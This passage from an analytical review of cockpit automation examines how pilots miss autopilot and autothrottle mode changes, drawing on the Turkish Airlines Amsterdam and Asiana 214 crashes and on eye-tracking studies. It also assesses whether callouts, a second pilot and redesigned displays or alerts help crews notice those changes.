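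After the stall warning, the first officer pushed the thrust levers about halfway forward. The captain then took over control, and the autothrottle, still in RETARD mode, pulled the levers back to idle. Nine seconds passed between the warning and full thrust. In simulator tests, the aircraft recovered if the pilot applied full thrust immediately.

### What the Board and Boeing concluded

In its main conclusion, the Board first cited the faulty altimeter and the late turn onto the approach, which disguised the mode change. It then said that the crew should have abandoned the landing at 1,000 feet, did not recognise the falling speed and rising nose, and did not carry out the stall recovery properly. It did not list a failure to read RETARD as a cause. The Board thought it entirely possible that the crew had not noticed the label, but it also concluded that they did not know enough to understand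 its significance.

This is close to Dekker's view, and the Board adopted his point about noticing an absence of change. They differ more over the crew's decisions. The Board stressed that airline rules required a go-around because the approach was not stable at 1,000 feet. Dekker tried to explain why continuing seemed reasonable at each step, and he rejected the idea that the crew had rushed. The Board also found that the airline's manual required pilots to call out mode changes, while Dekker wrote that it required only a check.

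Boeing had already considered the problem in 2004, when its safety review board discussed two flights on which a false altimeter reading had triggered the same mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing concluded that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warning to intervene. The Dutch Safety Board disagreed and said that Boeing should at least have told pilots about the effect on the autothrottle.

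After the crash, the Board asked Boeing to consider a procedure for handling the fault in flight. Boeing declined because such a checklist must begin with a failure that pilots can readily identify, and this one produced no alert. That objection is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the earlier conclusion that the warnings were adequate. Dekker criticised Boeing's advice to pilots after the accident for telling them, in effect, to watch the machine more closely while a single faulty sensor could still cause the same failure.

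Duvar English's *Boeing's responsibility 'buried' in safety report on fatal 2009 Turkish Airlines crash* summarises a later New York Times investigation, which reported that unpublished expert studies had found "risky design choices and faulty safety assessments" by Boeing. Duvar English presents this as contradicting the Board's final report, but it overstates the contrast, since that report says Boeing could have recognised the safety risk. However, the Board's report gives the design of the automation less weight than Dekker does.

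### Asiana flight 214, 2013

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco in clear weather. Three of the 291 passengers died. The pilot flying was an experienced A320 captain with 33 hours on the 777, according to AIN's *Asiana 214*. The pilot monitoring had 3,200 hours on the 777 but was supervising a trainee for the first time, and a third pilot was observing.

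*Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2014) describes the sequence of mode changes. The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying selected flight level change to descend faster. But less than a minute earlier he had set the target altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft began to climb towards it. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. None of the three pilots noticed that this changed the autothrottle mode to HOLD, in which the autothrottle does not control airspeed.

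HOLD lets a pilot adjust the thrust briefly without disengaging the autothrottle. In older aircraft, the pilot had to disengage it first, according to Roger Cox, a senior NTSB investigator. With HOLD, the autothrottle detects that the pilot has moved the levers and stops controlling them, but it also stops protecting the aircraft from flying too slowly. On the 777, that protection works when the autothrottle is off but not when it is in HOLD.

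According to early flight data in AeroInside's *Asiana B772 at San Francisco on Jul 6th 2013*, the autopilot disconnected 82 seconds before impact. HOLD must have appeared on the FMA soon afterwards. The correct approach speed was 137 knots, and the aircraft was flying at 149 knots 54 seconds before impact, 134 knots at 34 seconds and 118 knots at 16 seconds. So the FMA had probably shown HOLD for about 45 seconds when the speed fell below 137 knots, and the pilots then had about 30 seconds before impact.

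The crew had plenty of other evidence. At 500 feet, the thrust levers were still at idle and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, instead of the required 700 or so. Lights beside the runway then showed that it was sinking below the correct path. But at 500 feet the speed had only just come down to the right value, and the aircraft was still slightly high. As in Amsterdam, an excess that the crew wanted to lose turned smoothly into a deficit.

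The crew became aware of the problem at about 200 feet but did not begin a go-around until they were below 100 feet. That was 11 seconds before impact, according to Moore, a writer for the US pilots' association AOPA, and investigators thought acting nine seconds earlier could have been enough to avoid it.

Reading HOLD might not have helped the pilot flying. Bramble, an NTSB investigator quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, said the pilot believed that the automation would resume controlling the speed after he moved the levers, and that the autothrottle would in any case keep the aircraft above a safe minimum. A pilot who believed this would not see HOLD as a warning, and might even think it meant that something was holding the speed. The more experienced pilot monitoring had a better chance of understanding it.

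The crew had two other opportunities, just before and just after the change to HOLD. The pilot flying did not announce flight level change when he selected it, and the pilot monitoring was probably busy with the flaps, so the pilot monitoring did not know about the mode that led to HOLD. Later, the crew followed an informal airline practice of switching both flight directors off and one back on, but the two were never off at the same time. If they had been, the autothrottle would have changed to a speed mode and held 137 knots.

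The NTSB named four probable causes: poor management of the descent, the unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and the late go-around. It said the complexity of the automation, which Boeing and Asiana had explained inadequately, contributed to the accident. Like the Dutch report, the NTSB report mentions the missed label in its account of the flight but does not list it as a separate cause.

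Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed. But KQED reported that the airline argued the pilots had reasonably expected the autothrottle to maintain the speed, and that Boeing should have designed it to do so. Cox gave this argument some support in Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash*, saying that if the low-speed protection had worked in HOLD, it would probably have added thrust 20 seconds before impact and might have prevented the accident.

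### How often does a missed change matter?

Another such accident happened in 1990, when an Indian Airlines A320 descended in a mode that kept the engines at idle and crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, killing 92 people, according to Claims Journal's *Asiana Crash Pilot Set Throttles He Didn't Understand to Idle* (2013). But such crashes are far rarer than flights on which pilots miss or misunderstand a mode.

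AIN reported that the autothrottle logic involved in the Asiana crash had been in service on Boeing's wide-body aircraft since the early 1980s. Other airlines told the NTSB that their pilots did not understand HOLD well, and one Asiana instructor knew of at least three times the logic had confused pilots. Yet the 777 had flown since 1995 without a fatal accident. False altimeter readings had also triggered RETARD in the air before 2009 without a crash.

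Voluntary reports capture few of these cases. Turkish Airlines pilots filed 550 safety reports in 2008, and none mentioned a radio altimeter fault or an unexpected RETARD. Data from several airlines showed that false altimeter readings occurred several times as often as pilots reported them.

Recorders on ordinary flights give a better idea of how often pilots overlook the state of the automation. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch examined data from more than 2,300 flights and found that an autothrottle warning lasted more than nine seconds on 2.5 percent of them, or nearly 60 flights, Claims Journal reported. The investigators took this as a sign that the pilots had not noticed the warning, although some may have noticed it and been slow to cancel it. Because the figure is for an explicit warning rather than a routine mode label, it can't be compared directly with the miss rates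 from the eye-tracking studies.

*Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), written by a joint group from the FAA and the aviation industry, contains the largest collection of incident data. It analysed accidents, major incidents, pilots' confidential reports and observations made on airline flights. It counts "mode selection errors" separately from errors in callouts and in cross-checking. This count doesn't show how often pilots missed a mode label, because a pilot can select the wrong mode and notice at once, or miss an automatic change without having selected anything. The group also reported that the accident rate was the lowest it had ever been.

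A rough calculation shows how frequent misses and rare accidents can go together. The 737 simulator study by Björklund and colleagues recorded more than 500 mode changes in 12 flights, or about 43 per flight. If a pilot fails to look at 40 percent of them, that is about 17 per flight. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that:

- one missed change in 1,000 leaves the aircraft in a mode the crew does not want;
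- one in 100 of those happens near the ground, in circumstances that disguise it;
- the crew fails to catch one in 1,000 of those in time from the speed, the flight path or a warning.

The result is one accident in about six million flights. Nobody has measured these three proportions, and different guesses would give a very different answer. But even if each proportion is only fairly small, together they would mean that 17 misses per flight lead to very few accidents.

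The calculation understates the risk in one respect, because it treats the conditions as independent. In the Amsterdam crash, the late turn onto the approach disguised the idle thrust and gave the crew extra work, which made both the second and third conditions more likely. The Dutch Safety Board observed that the individual factors in the crash, and even some combinations of them, occur somewhere in the world every day, and it considered only the full combination unique.

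### Hindsight and the missed label

Someone who knows how a flight ended can easily pick out the one label that would have revealed the problem. In Dekker's view, hindsight reduces a situation full of competing demands to a simple choice between seeing that label and not seeing it. He distinguishes between data that were available in the cockpit and data that the crew could realistically have observed, given their other tasks and what they knew. Showing that RETARD was on the display establishes only that it was available.

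In the eye-tracking studies, pilots often did not look at a new label, on flights that mostly went well. Investigators who examine any flight closely enough will therefore probably find missed labels, so a missed label found after a crash did not necessarily cause it. To show that misses cause accidents, researchers would need to compare crews who recovered from an unwanted mode with crews who met the same mode and did not recover.

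The labels still mattered. In Amsterdam, the Board noted, RETARD was at first the crew's only indication that the autothrottle would not maintain the selected speed, and it appeared 70 seconds before the speed fell too low. The Asiana crew had perhaps 45 seconds of warning from HOLD. A pilot who had read and understood either label would have had ample time to add thrust. But a glance at the airspeed during the last half minute could also have saved both aircraft, without any knowledge of the modes.

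## Do callouts and a second pilot close the gap?

Airlines ask pilots to call out mode changes because a pilot has to look at the FMA to read the label aloud, and because the other pilot then hears which mode is on and can object if it is not the one they expected. Even without callouts, a second pilot should help, because two people watching the same display ought to miss fewer changes than one. The evidence for these benefits is weaker than one would hope.

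### What crews have to say

Airbus and Boeing recommend these callouts but do not require them, as the FAA advisory committee on airline training noted in 2016. In 2009, Dekker described Boeing's guidance as telling crews to "check" the modes, which they could do aloud or silently. Boeing may have since changed its advice, or the two descriptions may come from different manuals.

The committee listed the strengths and weaknesses of the four approaches that airlines can take.

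| Approach | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Say every change aloud | Both pilots should know the active mode, if the speaker is thinking and not just reciting | Adds work, and busy crews drop it |
| Point to the label | Works even when the other pilot is briefly occupied | Busy crews are likely to drop this too |
| Check silently | Keeps the flight deck quiet | Nobody can tell whether a pilot has checked |
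| Combine these, depending on the change | Saves the most effort for unusual or critical changes | Pilots need extra training |

The committee's example of a combined procedure is an Airbus descent at an imaginary airline. The pilot flying does not have to announce open descent, the airline's standard mode, but must call out any other vertical mode after checking that it has engaged. The pilot monitoring then checks the FMA as well. When the aircraft starts to level off, one pilot reads out the capture label ("Alt star") and the other confirms it. Both pilots check altitude hold silently.

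Such a rule spares crews a lot of talking. However, pilots can call out an unexpected change only if they have noticed it, so this part of the rule depends on the noticing it is meant to ensure.

### Speaking before looking

The 737 simulator study by Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) is the main test of whether callouts make pilots look at the FMA. Six crews flew from Amsterdam to London twice, swapping roles for the second flight, while eye trackers recorded where both pilots looked. Pilots were supposed to look at the FMA after a mode change and then call out the new mode. The table shows what the crews did, based on totals from Mumaw and colleagues and the assumption that each callout or remark concerned a different change.

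| What the crew did | Mode changes | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Formal callout after a look at the FMA | 32 | 6 |
| Formal callout without looking first | 114 | 22 |
| Informal remark after a look at the FMA | 7 | 1 |
| Informal remark without looking first | 37 | 7 |
| Nothing said | 331 | 64 |
| Total | 521 | 100 |

(Dekker gives the total as 512. Someone has probably swapped two digits, and the difference is too small to matter.)

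The crews formally called out 28 percent of the mode changes, and in 78 percent of those callouts, the speaker had not looked at the FMA first. Dekker counted only 29 changes for which a crew followed the official procedure, which works out to more than 40 violations per hour of flying. Crews break the procedure so often that it poorly describes how they work.

The eye trackers may have missed some looks. They produced no usable data for 103 of the 521 changes. If the same share of callouts was affected, about 29 of the 146 would have no record of the speaker's gaze. Even if the speaker had looked first in all 29 cases, pilots would still have made 85 callouts (58 percent) without looking.

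Pilots can name a mode without reading its label if they have just pressed its button or can see from the altimeter that it is due. Dekker reports that the pilots in this study seemed to rely more on the control panel than on the FMA. If so, they would have called out the mode they had selected or expected.

Such a callout is usually correct, because the automation usually does what the pilot selected. When it does not, the other pilot hears confirmation of something that has not happened. Before a Boeing 737 crashed at Douala, Cameroon, in 2007, the captain called out "command", believing he had engaged the autopilot. It had not engaged, and the aircraft continued to roll.

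Some pilots in the simulator may have looked at the FMA just after speaking, which would also be a useful check. Neither Dekker nor Mumaw and colleagues say how often this happened.

### Callouts that crews drop

Goteman studied how pilots balance mode callouts against their other work in *Airborne cognitive systems in search of an appropriate context* (2006). The following year, Goteman and Dekker published results, probably from the same study, for 19 flights on which expert observers rated the crew's workload. According to Dekker's summary, crews left out four or five mode callouts per flight, or about 15 percent. In busy periods, such as the approach, they left out 21 of 40, or 53 percent. They did not make the missing callouts later, and their communication with air traffic control did not suffer.

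Most of the omissions happened outside busy periods, though. The averages imply about 570 mode changes over the 19 flights. If the 40 were the only changes in busy periods, crews left out about 12 percent of callouts during the rest of the flights, and those omissions made up roughly three-quarters of the total. Crews were about four times as likely to omit a callout under a heavy workload, but they spent much more time under a moderate one.

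The omission rate also varied by type of mode. Crews left out 19 percent of lateral callouts and 17 percent of vertical ones, but only 6 percent of autothrottle callouts. Dekker does not explain the difference.

These crews called out about 85 percent of mode changes, three times the rate in the 737 simulator study. The airlines may have had different rules, or the researchers may have counted different things as a mode change. Dekker gives no eye-tracking results for the 19 flights, so these pilots may have talked about the modes more without looking at the FMA more often.

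The simulator study also included a missed approach, during which several modes can change within seconds. One co-pilot made a mode callout during it. The other co-pilots and all the captains said nothing about the modes, even informally. There were too few callouts to test statistically whether workload had an effect, but their scarcity is consistent with the pattern on the 19 flights.

Some airlines also told the working group on flight deck automation that they had tried requiring crews to talk through every mode change, then went back to their old rule or weakened the new one. Crews found it a burden and saw little point in announcing changes that both pilots expected. Observers on airline flights also saw crews miss or deliberately skip callouts when busy near an airport.

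### Did neither pilot look?

The researchers tracked both pilots in the 737 simulator study, so the 40 percent miss rate could be how often neither pilot looked or how often an individual pilot failed to look.

The figure probably means that neither pilot looked. Dekker, who co-wrote the study, writes that "the flight crews" never saw two out of five changes. Mumaw and colleagues also give the figure as a share of mode changes, without dividing it between the pilots. However, Dekker says "never" where Mumaw and colleagues say "within 20 seconds", so these summaries may not be worded precisely enough to rely on. Separate rates for each pilot would settle the question, but neither summary includes them.

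A second pilot helps less if both pilots tend to miss the same changes. Suppose each pilot fails to look at a third of changes, roughly the 20-second rate in the 747-400 study. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same change one time in nine (1/3 × 1/3), or 11 percent of the time. If they always missed the same changes, the crew would miss a third of them, the same as one pilot alone.

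The same arithmetic can be applied to the 40 percent figure, assuming that both pilots are equally likely to miss a change.

| What the 40 percent measures | How the pilots' misses are related | Each pilot misses (percent) | Both miss (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that neither pilot looked at | Independent | 63 | 40 |
| Changes that neither pilot looked at | Always the same changes | 40 | 40 |
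| Changes that an individual pilot did not look at | Independent | 40 | 16 |
| Changes that an individual pilot did not look at | Always the same changes | 40 | 40 |

If neither pilot looked at 40 percent of the changes, then each pilot must have missed at least that many. They may have missed almost the same changes, in which case the second pilot helped little. Or their misses may have been independent, with each pilot missing 63 percent, nearly twice the rate of the 747-400 pilots. The overlap could also have been somewhere between these two cases.

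Pilots might look less often when they know a colleague is also watching. The 747-400 pilots flew with a member of the research team, so they may have felt they had to do more of the monitoring themselves. But the two studies also used different aircraft, pilots and flights, so the comparison can't show whether this happened.

The two pilots' misses are unlikely to be completely independent. Many mode changes happen when both pilots are busy, such as at the start of a descent, and a label that is hard to notice is equally hard to notice from both seats.

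### Where two pilots look

Two pilots would cover the displays better if they divided the work, with one of them paying special attention to the FMA. *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (Jarvis, 2017) tested whether crews do this. Seventeen Boeing 737 crews, all current airline pilots, flew simulated arrivals into London Heathrow while both pilots wore eye-tracking glasses. Each pilot flew and monitored once with the autopilot on and once with it off. The table gives the average time, out of 375 seconds, that they spent looking at the two most-used displays.

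| Display | Autopilot | Pilot flying | Pilot monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude indicator | Off | 213 | 58 |
| Attitude indicator | On | 48 | 40 |
| Navigation display | Off | 18 | 36 |
| Navigation display | On | 52 | 50 |

With the autopilot off, the two pilots had clearly different patterns of attention, because the pilot flying by hand must constantly watch the attitude indicator. With it on, their patterns were almost the same. The pilot flying shifted a lot of attention from the attitude indicator to the navigation display, and the pilot monitoring shifted some the same way instead of compensating, so the crew's combined time on the attitude indicator fell by about two-thirds.

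Jarvis suggested that some accidents blamed on "inadequate" monitoring may have happened because both pilots were monitoring the same things. The idea is plausible, but these averages cannot show that the pilots looked at the same display at the same moment, because two pilots who each look at a display for 50 seconds in six minutes may be taking turns. Jarvis also acknowledged that the arrivals involved a lot of navigation, which may have drawn both pilots to the navigation display. The study did not report results for the FMA separately.

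Reynal and colleagues measured looks at the FMA in their 777 and A330 crews, and the two pilots' shares differed by only one percentage point. According to Mumaw and colleagues, the two pilots' shares were also similar for airspeed (8 and 7 percent), altitude (10 percent each) and heading (4 percent each). They differed greatly only for the attitude indicator, at 31 percent for the pilot flying and 16 percent for the pilot monitoring. So neither pilot seems to have treated the FMA as a special responsibility.

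The pilot monitoring does not always follow the other pilot's shifts of attention. In an A320 simulator study, *Effects of the automation level on gaze behavior*, crews flew approaches by hand with the flight director and autothrust both on, with only the flight director on, or with both off. These settings changed where the pilot flying looked, but had no significant effect on the pilot monitoring's basic gaze measures. Jarvis found parallel monitoring when the autopilot was on, and it was off in this study, so the two findings don't directly conflict.

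Two pilots can overlook the same thing, as in a September 2007 incident near Bournemouth that the UK CAA's *Monitoring Matters* (2013) uses as a case study. A Boeing 737-300 was slowing on final approach with the engines at idle when the autothrottle disconnected. A red light flashed for about a minute and the autothrottle label disappeared from the PFD, but neither pilot responded. They expected the speed to fall while they lowered the flaps, and they then went through the landing checklist.

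The captain, who was monitoring, noticed only after putting the checklist away that the speed was 125 knots, 10 below the selected value. He took control and abandoned the landing. The aircraft pitched up steeply and stalled before the crew recovered and landed safely on a second approach. Both pilots had been working on the same tasks and had the same reason to think nothing was wrong.

### Catching the other pilot's slips

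A pilot who notices a problem also has to speak up. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) looked at how often crews on ordinary airline flights corrected deviations from procedure. Berman observed 60 flights from the cockpit at three airlines and tried to record every deviation he could see, however minor. He recorded 899, of which 391 concerned monitoring.

More than half of the monitoring cases (211, about 3.5 per flight) were late or missing callouts. Most of these (140) were the "1,000 feet to go" call that pilots make before reaching a selected altitude. This is not a mode callout, so the figures do not measure how often crews fail to announce mode changes. But it has a similar purpose and a similar weakness, because the autopilot will usually level off correctly whether or not anyone makes the call.

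| Departure from procedure | Cases | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Late or missing callout | 211 | 12 |
| Required verification left out | 113 | 1 |
| Mistake on the mode control panel | 18 | 14 |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 |

Crews were therefore good at catching some kinds of mistake. Dismukes and Berman thought the large differences in how often mistakes were caught might reflect how conspicuous their consequences were and how dangerous they seemed. A wrong setting on the control panel may soon send the aircraft the wrong way, or the other pilot may notice it when checking the panel. A missing callout has no immediate effect, and the crew loses only a chance to catch some other error.

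A pilot may also notice a missing callout and decide not to mention it. The pilot flying can't be sure that the other pilot has forgotten the "1,000 feet" call until the altitude alert chimes, and by then there is little point in mentioning it. A first officer who points out every harmless slip may create tension. Dismukes and Berman found that captains who were monitoring caught 27.9 percent of the other pilot's departures from procedure, compared with 12.1 percent for first officers. Captains may notice more or be readier to speak, but an observer who can only hear what pilots say can't tell which.

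The researchers examined the consequences of the deviations from procedure that Berman recorded on about half of the flights. Of these, 89 percent had no visible effect beyond slightly weakening a safeguard. Pilots had many opportunities for error and performed the great majority of checks correctly. They also knew that someone was watching, which probably reduced the number of deviations.

### Callouts as a way to coordinate

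Dekker defends callouts on different grounds. On his reading of the research, pilots use them mainly to coordinate, by telling each other what they are doing with the aircraft, rather than to detect or remember mode changes. He found some of this coordination in the voice recording from the Turkish Airlines flight that crashed near Amsterdam. Eight mode changes occurred during the approach below 4,000 feet, counting modes that were only armed. The crew called out one of them, with the words "localizer capture", and made a related remark about three others, such as repeating the heading they had selected.

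Callouts of this kind can help even if the speaker has not looked at the FMA. If the pilot flying in the Asiana crash had named the flight level change button as he pressed it, the more experienced pilot would have had a chance to object. But such a callout would not have alerted either pilot when the autothrottle later went into HOLD, because neither had selected that mode and so neither had an intention to announce.

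The coordination argument is therefore strongest for mode changes that pilots make themselves. When the automation changes modes by itself, a callout is useful only if a pilot has noticed the change or correctly predicted it. The CAA guidance also lists speaking to the other pilot as an output of monitoring, along with gestures and taking notes. If that is right, requiring callouts will do little to help a pilot who is not already monitoring.

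Callouts have a practical advantage for airlines because instructors can hear them. The FAA committee pointed out that nobody can observe a silent check. But many pilots speak without looking, so an instructor who hears the right words can't be sure the pilot checked. The committee put more weight on pilots understanding what a mode would do and which mode would follow, and wrote that calling out modes was not its main concern.

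No published study appears to have compared crews who must call out every mode change with similar crews who don't have to. The two studies that timed pilots' looks after routine mode changes did not compare callout rules. The committee wrote that crews were more aware of their modes in trials where they called out every change, but it did not name the trials or give figures, and it described the research on this approach as mixed.

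In a useful experiment, crews would fly the same route under different callout rules, with eye trackers on both pilots, and researchers would occasionally engage a mode other than the one the pilot had selected. They could count how often each group caught the wrong mode before it affected the flight path. They could also check whether the pilot who caught it had been reading the label aloud, had heard the other pilot read it, or had noticed the aircraft behaving oddly.

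## Do more noticeable or clearer displays help?

Callouts and a second pilot rely on crews to use the existing FMA better. Designers have also tried changing the display. Some designs are meant for pilots who aren't looking at the FMA, and others for pilots who read the label but don't know what it means. A design that solves one of these problems may not help with the other, and some experiments measured neither problem directly.

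### Cues for a pilot who is looking elsewhere

Pilots can feel a vibration wherever they are looking. In a 1999 simulator study, Sklar and Sarter signalled uncommanded mode changes with a visual cue, a vibration on the wrist, or both. Pilots noticed more of the changes and responded faster when they had the vibration. The vibration and the visual tasks they were doing at the time did not interfere with each other. In 2001, Nikolic and Sarter found similar benefits from two visual displays designed for peripheral vision, which interfered with other tasks no more than the existing kind of annunciation did.

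Both studies measured whether pilots noticed mode changes and how quickly, which is more than most later work did. A buzz on the wrist signals only that something has changed, so the pilot still has to look up, read the label and work out what it means. A simulator session also can't show whether pilots would still respond to the cue after feeling it dozens of times a day for a year.

Another option is to move the FMA to where pilots already look for modes. In 2016, researchers at Cranfield University in England put it at the left end of the mode control panel, on the glareshield below the windscreen of a 747 simulator. They recruited 14 avionics engineers, eight private pilots and only three commercial pilots. After discarding six unusable eye-tracking recordings, they compared nine participants who had the FMA in its usual place with ten who had it on the glareshield. Each flew a short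 approach by hand.

Participants had to call out mode changes, but the researchers compared the two positions by eye movements and pupil size, not by how many changes participants caught. Participants looked at the FMA about equally often in both positions. Their fixations averaged 279 milliseconds on the glareshield and 337 on the PFD, which the researchers took as a sign that the glareshield version was easier to read. The difference could easily be due to chance, because the averages varied by well over 100 milliseconds within each small group. Shorter fixations are also not clearly better, since Boeing 777 pilots in the recall experiment by Diez and colleagues tended to look longer at the items they later remembered.

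### Alerts that depend on the pilot's gaze

An eye tracker in the cockpit could limit alerts to changes that the pilot has not looked at. Schwerd and Schulte, in *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting in an Aircraft Cockpit*, built such a system for a fast-jet simulator. It stores the value that each instrument showed when the pilot last looked at it, and continuously compares this with the current value:

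AD = 1 − e^(−|d|/c)

AD, or "awareness deviation", runs from 0 towards 1. The difference between the stored and current values is d, and c is a constant that sets how large a difference matters in the task. If AD stays above 0.6 for a few seconds, a computer voice names the neglected item, for example "altitude". With c set to 200 feet for altitude, AD reaches 0.6 at a difference of about 183 feet.

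The same formula works for text, with d set to 1 if the label has changed since the pilot last looked and 0 otherwise. With c also set to 1, a single unseen change gives an AD of 0.63, just enough to start the countdown to an alert. The method would therefore suit an FMA, although Schwerd and Schulte did not test it on one.

Ten pilots flew two half-hour trials by hand, the first without alerts and the second with them. Half were professionals, and all held at least a glider licence. The table shows how long they took to look at the relevant display after something changed.

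| Event | Without alerts (seconds) | With alerts (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| System warning | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| New text message | 7.9 | 3.2 |
| Altitude disturbance | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Speed disturbance | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| New leg of the route | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The large improvements for warnings and messages came mainly from eliminating a few very late looks. This is the effect the system should have, since the voice alert played only after a pilot had failed to look for five seconds. But there were only 20 warnings in each trial, and every pilot flew the trial with alerts second, after half an hour of practice. The slower response to new route legs may be due to chance, or the other alerts may have distracted pilots from the route.

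The system would be harder to use in an airliner. Schwerd and Schulte placed their instruments far apart, but on a PFD their tracker's average error of about one degree would be enough to confuse the FMA with the attitude indicator. The system also assumes that a pilot who has looked at something knows what it showed, so it would not have alerted the nine 747-400 pilots who looked at VNAV ALT during the cruise and did nothing about it.

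### What extra alerts cost

At the mode-change rate in the 737 simulator study, a vibration for every change would go off about 43 times per flight, mostly for changes the crew had selected or expected. A gaze-triggered alert that waited 20 seconds would go off about 17 times, but many of those changes would still be harmless, and 20 seconds may be too long to wait for the few harmful ones.

Pilots quickly lose patience with unnecessary alerts. Some in the fast-jet simulator lost trust in the system after it alerted them a few times while their flight path was within limits, and the alerts added to the stress of pilots who were already busy. Schwerd and Schulte cite an earlier cockpit system, by Lounis and colleagues, that compared pilots' gaze with a database of normal scanning and gave a spoken alert when they neglected an instrument. The alerts redirected pilots' attention but did not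 improve their performance, and these pilots also complained of false alarms.

Another drawback of sound is that pilots need to hear the radio and each other. When Cranfield researchers raised the idea of announcing mode changes by sound, the professional pilots in their experiment strongly opposed it.

One compromise is to alert the crew only to changes that matter, but the automation would have to identify them. In 2003, a US government and industry safety team, quoted by Rosenkrans, recommended that new designs at least give an alert when the selected mode conflicts with the aircraft's energy state, roughly its combination of speed and height. Such alerts would be rare and hard to dismiss.

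Alerts based on energy would also come later than the mode change. In the Turkish Airlines crash near Amsterdam, such an alert could hardly have sounded before the speed fell below the selected value, more than a minute after RETARD appeared. That would still have left the crew ample time to add thrust.

### Labels that describe what the aircraft is doing

Conventional labels describe how the automation controls the aircraft, and pilots must infer the resulting behaviour, which can be hard. On the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, the FMA shows PITCH and IDLE in two different kinds of descent, and only the target speed beside them differs. In one, a controller has kept the aircraft level past its ideal descent point, and the automation descends at a higher speed to get back to the planned path quickly. In the other, the planned path is too steep, and the automation holds the normal speed and waits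 for the path to flatten out.

In *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998) replaced these labels with LATE DESCENT and DESCENT OVERSPEED, and gave the other vertical behaviours similar names, such as CLIMB and EARLY DESCENT. They tested 27 MD-11 pilots, nearly all from Federal Express, in three groups. One group used the ordinary FMA, the second used it after a computer tutorial on vertical guidance, and the third took the tutorial and used the new labels. The researchers stopped the simulated flight from Portland to Seattle eight times to ask the pilots what the aircraft was doing and what would happen next.

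| Task | Ordinary labels (percent correct) | Ordinary labels and tutorial | New labels and tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set out the next FMA display | 79 | 86 | 91 |
| Identify the aircraft's current behaviour | 60 | 70 | 83 |
| Give the current behaviour and targets | 65 | 70 | 80 |
| Give the next behaviour and targets | 79 | 77 | 83 |

Pilots with the new labels did better on every measure, although they averaged only 604 hours on the MD-11, compared with 1,672 in the group with ordinary labels and no tutorial. But Feary and colleagues acknowledge that the pilots with the new labels also had an easier test. To specify the next display, they chose one behaviour label, while the others had to choose two control modes. The answer sheet also used the same names as the new FMA, and the displays stayed on during the questions, so a pilot could answer some questions by copying the label.

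A supporter of the new labels could reply that they are meant to do this, because pilots should not have to translate PITCH and IDLE into a kind of descent. That is reasonable for questions about what the aircraft is doing now. Predicting what it will do next requires more understanding, and the new labels led by only four to six points on that composite score.

The researchers told pilots when to think about the modes, so the experiment did not test whether they would notice mode changes. The new FMA also lacked the labels showing whether pitch or thrust controlled the speed, and several pilots wanted them back. The Asiana crew needed this kind of information, because their autothrottle had stopped controlling the speed.

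### Green borders around the numbers

On a Boeing 777, a pilot who wants to know what is controlling the airspeed may have to read the autothrottle label, remember that HOLD and THR do not control speed, read the pitch label, and then check that the autopilot is on. In *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot’s Monitoring Performance*, Li, Horn and colleagues (2020) drew a green border around the airspeed, altitude or heading whenever the automation was controlling it, so that a pilot reading the number could see this without working through those steps.

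Twenty participants, with 40 to 11,000 flight hours, watched a recorded approach to London Gatwick on both versions of the display. They called out an average of 3.5 mode changes with the ordinary PFD and 4.8 with the borders. The recording contained six label changes. If the researchers counted all six, the borders raised the detection rate from 58 to 80 percent.

That is a substantial gain, but the set-up favoured the borders. Participants did not have to fly, but they did have to call out every 10-knot change in airspeed and every 100-foot change in altitude, which kept them looking where the borders appeared. Airline pilots also look at those numbers often, but they have to use the radio, talk to the other pilot and watch the navigation display as well.

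The researchers instructed participants to report changes in the FMA text, not to explain them. The study therefore provides evidence mainly about noticing, even though the display was designed to make the modes easier to understand. With the borders, participants also had smaller pupils, made shorter fixations and rated mental demand lower, which Li and colleagues interpreted as signs of easier processing. None of these measures shows that a pilot would recognise a dangerous mode.

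The borders might also work less well for some of the most serious changes. When the Asiana autothrottle went into HOLD, the border around the airspeed would presumably have disappeared, and a pilot may not notice that it is gone. Li and colleagues warn that the borders could also distract pilots from less conspicuous information, and that habits learned on the old display could cause mistakes on the new one.

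### A picture of the path ahead

A side view of the flight path can show where the automation is taking the aircraft before the mode label changes. Vakil built one at MIT, described in *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display* (1996). The display plotted the planned and predicted paths against altitude, named the current and expected modes, and marked where the automation would switch between them.

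Eight airline pilots with glass-cockpit experience monitored simulated flights while Vakil acted as the pilot flying. They pressed a button and spoke up when they noticed a mode problem. Each pilot encountered seven kinds of problem twice, once with the new display and once without. The two flights used different airspace so that the second would look unfamiliar. A third of the flights contained no problem.

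| Problem | Effect of the display | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| A climb instruction too demanding for the aircraft | Noticed 61 seconds sooner | 95 percent |
| A steep descent that leads to excessive speed | Noticed 40 seconds sooner | 95 percent |
| Loss of the glideslope signal | Noticed 17 seconds sooner | 80 percent |
| A tailwind that turns VNAV PTH into VNAV SPD | Noticed 5 seconds sooner | Not significant |
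| A sudden climb after the flaps go down too early | Noticed 1 second later | Not significant |
| Failure to level off | 46 feet less deviation | Not significant |
| Wrong altitude set on the control panel | 117 feet more deviation | Not significant |

In the two cases with large gains, pilots could see on the display that the aircraft would run out of speed margin and miss its altitude restriction. They often reported the problem before the automation changed modes. The gains are probably real. If the display had made no difference, two or more of seven independent comparisons would reach the 95 percent level only about 4 percent of the time.

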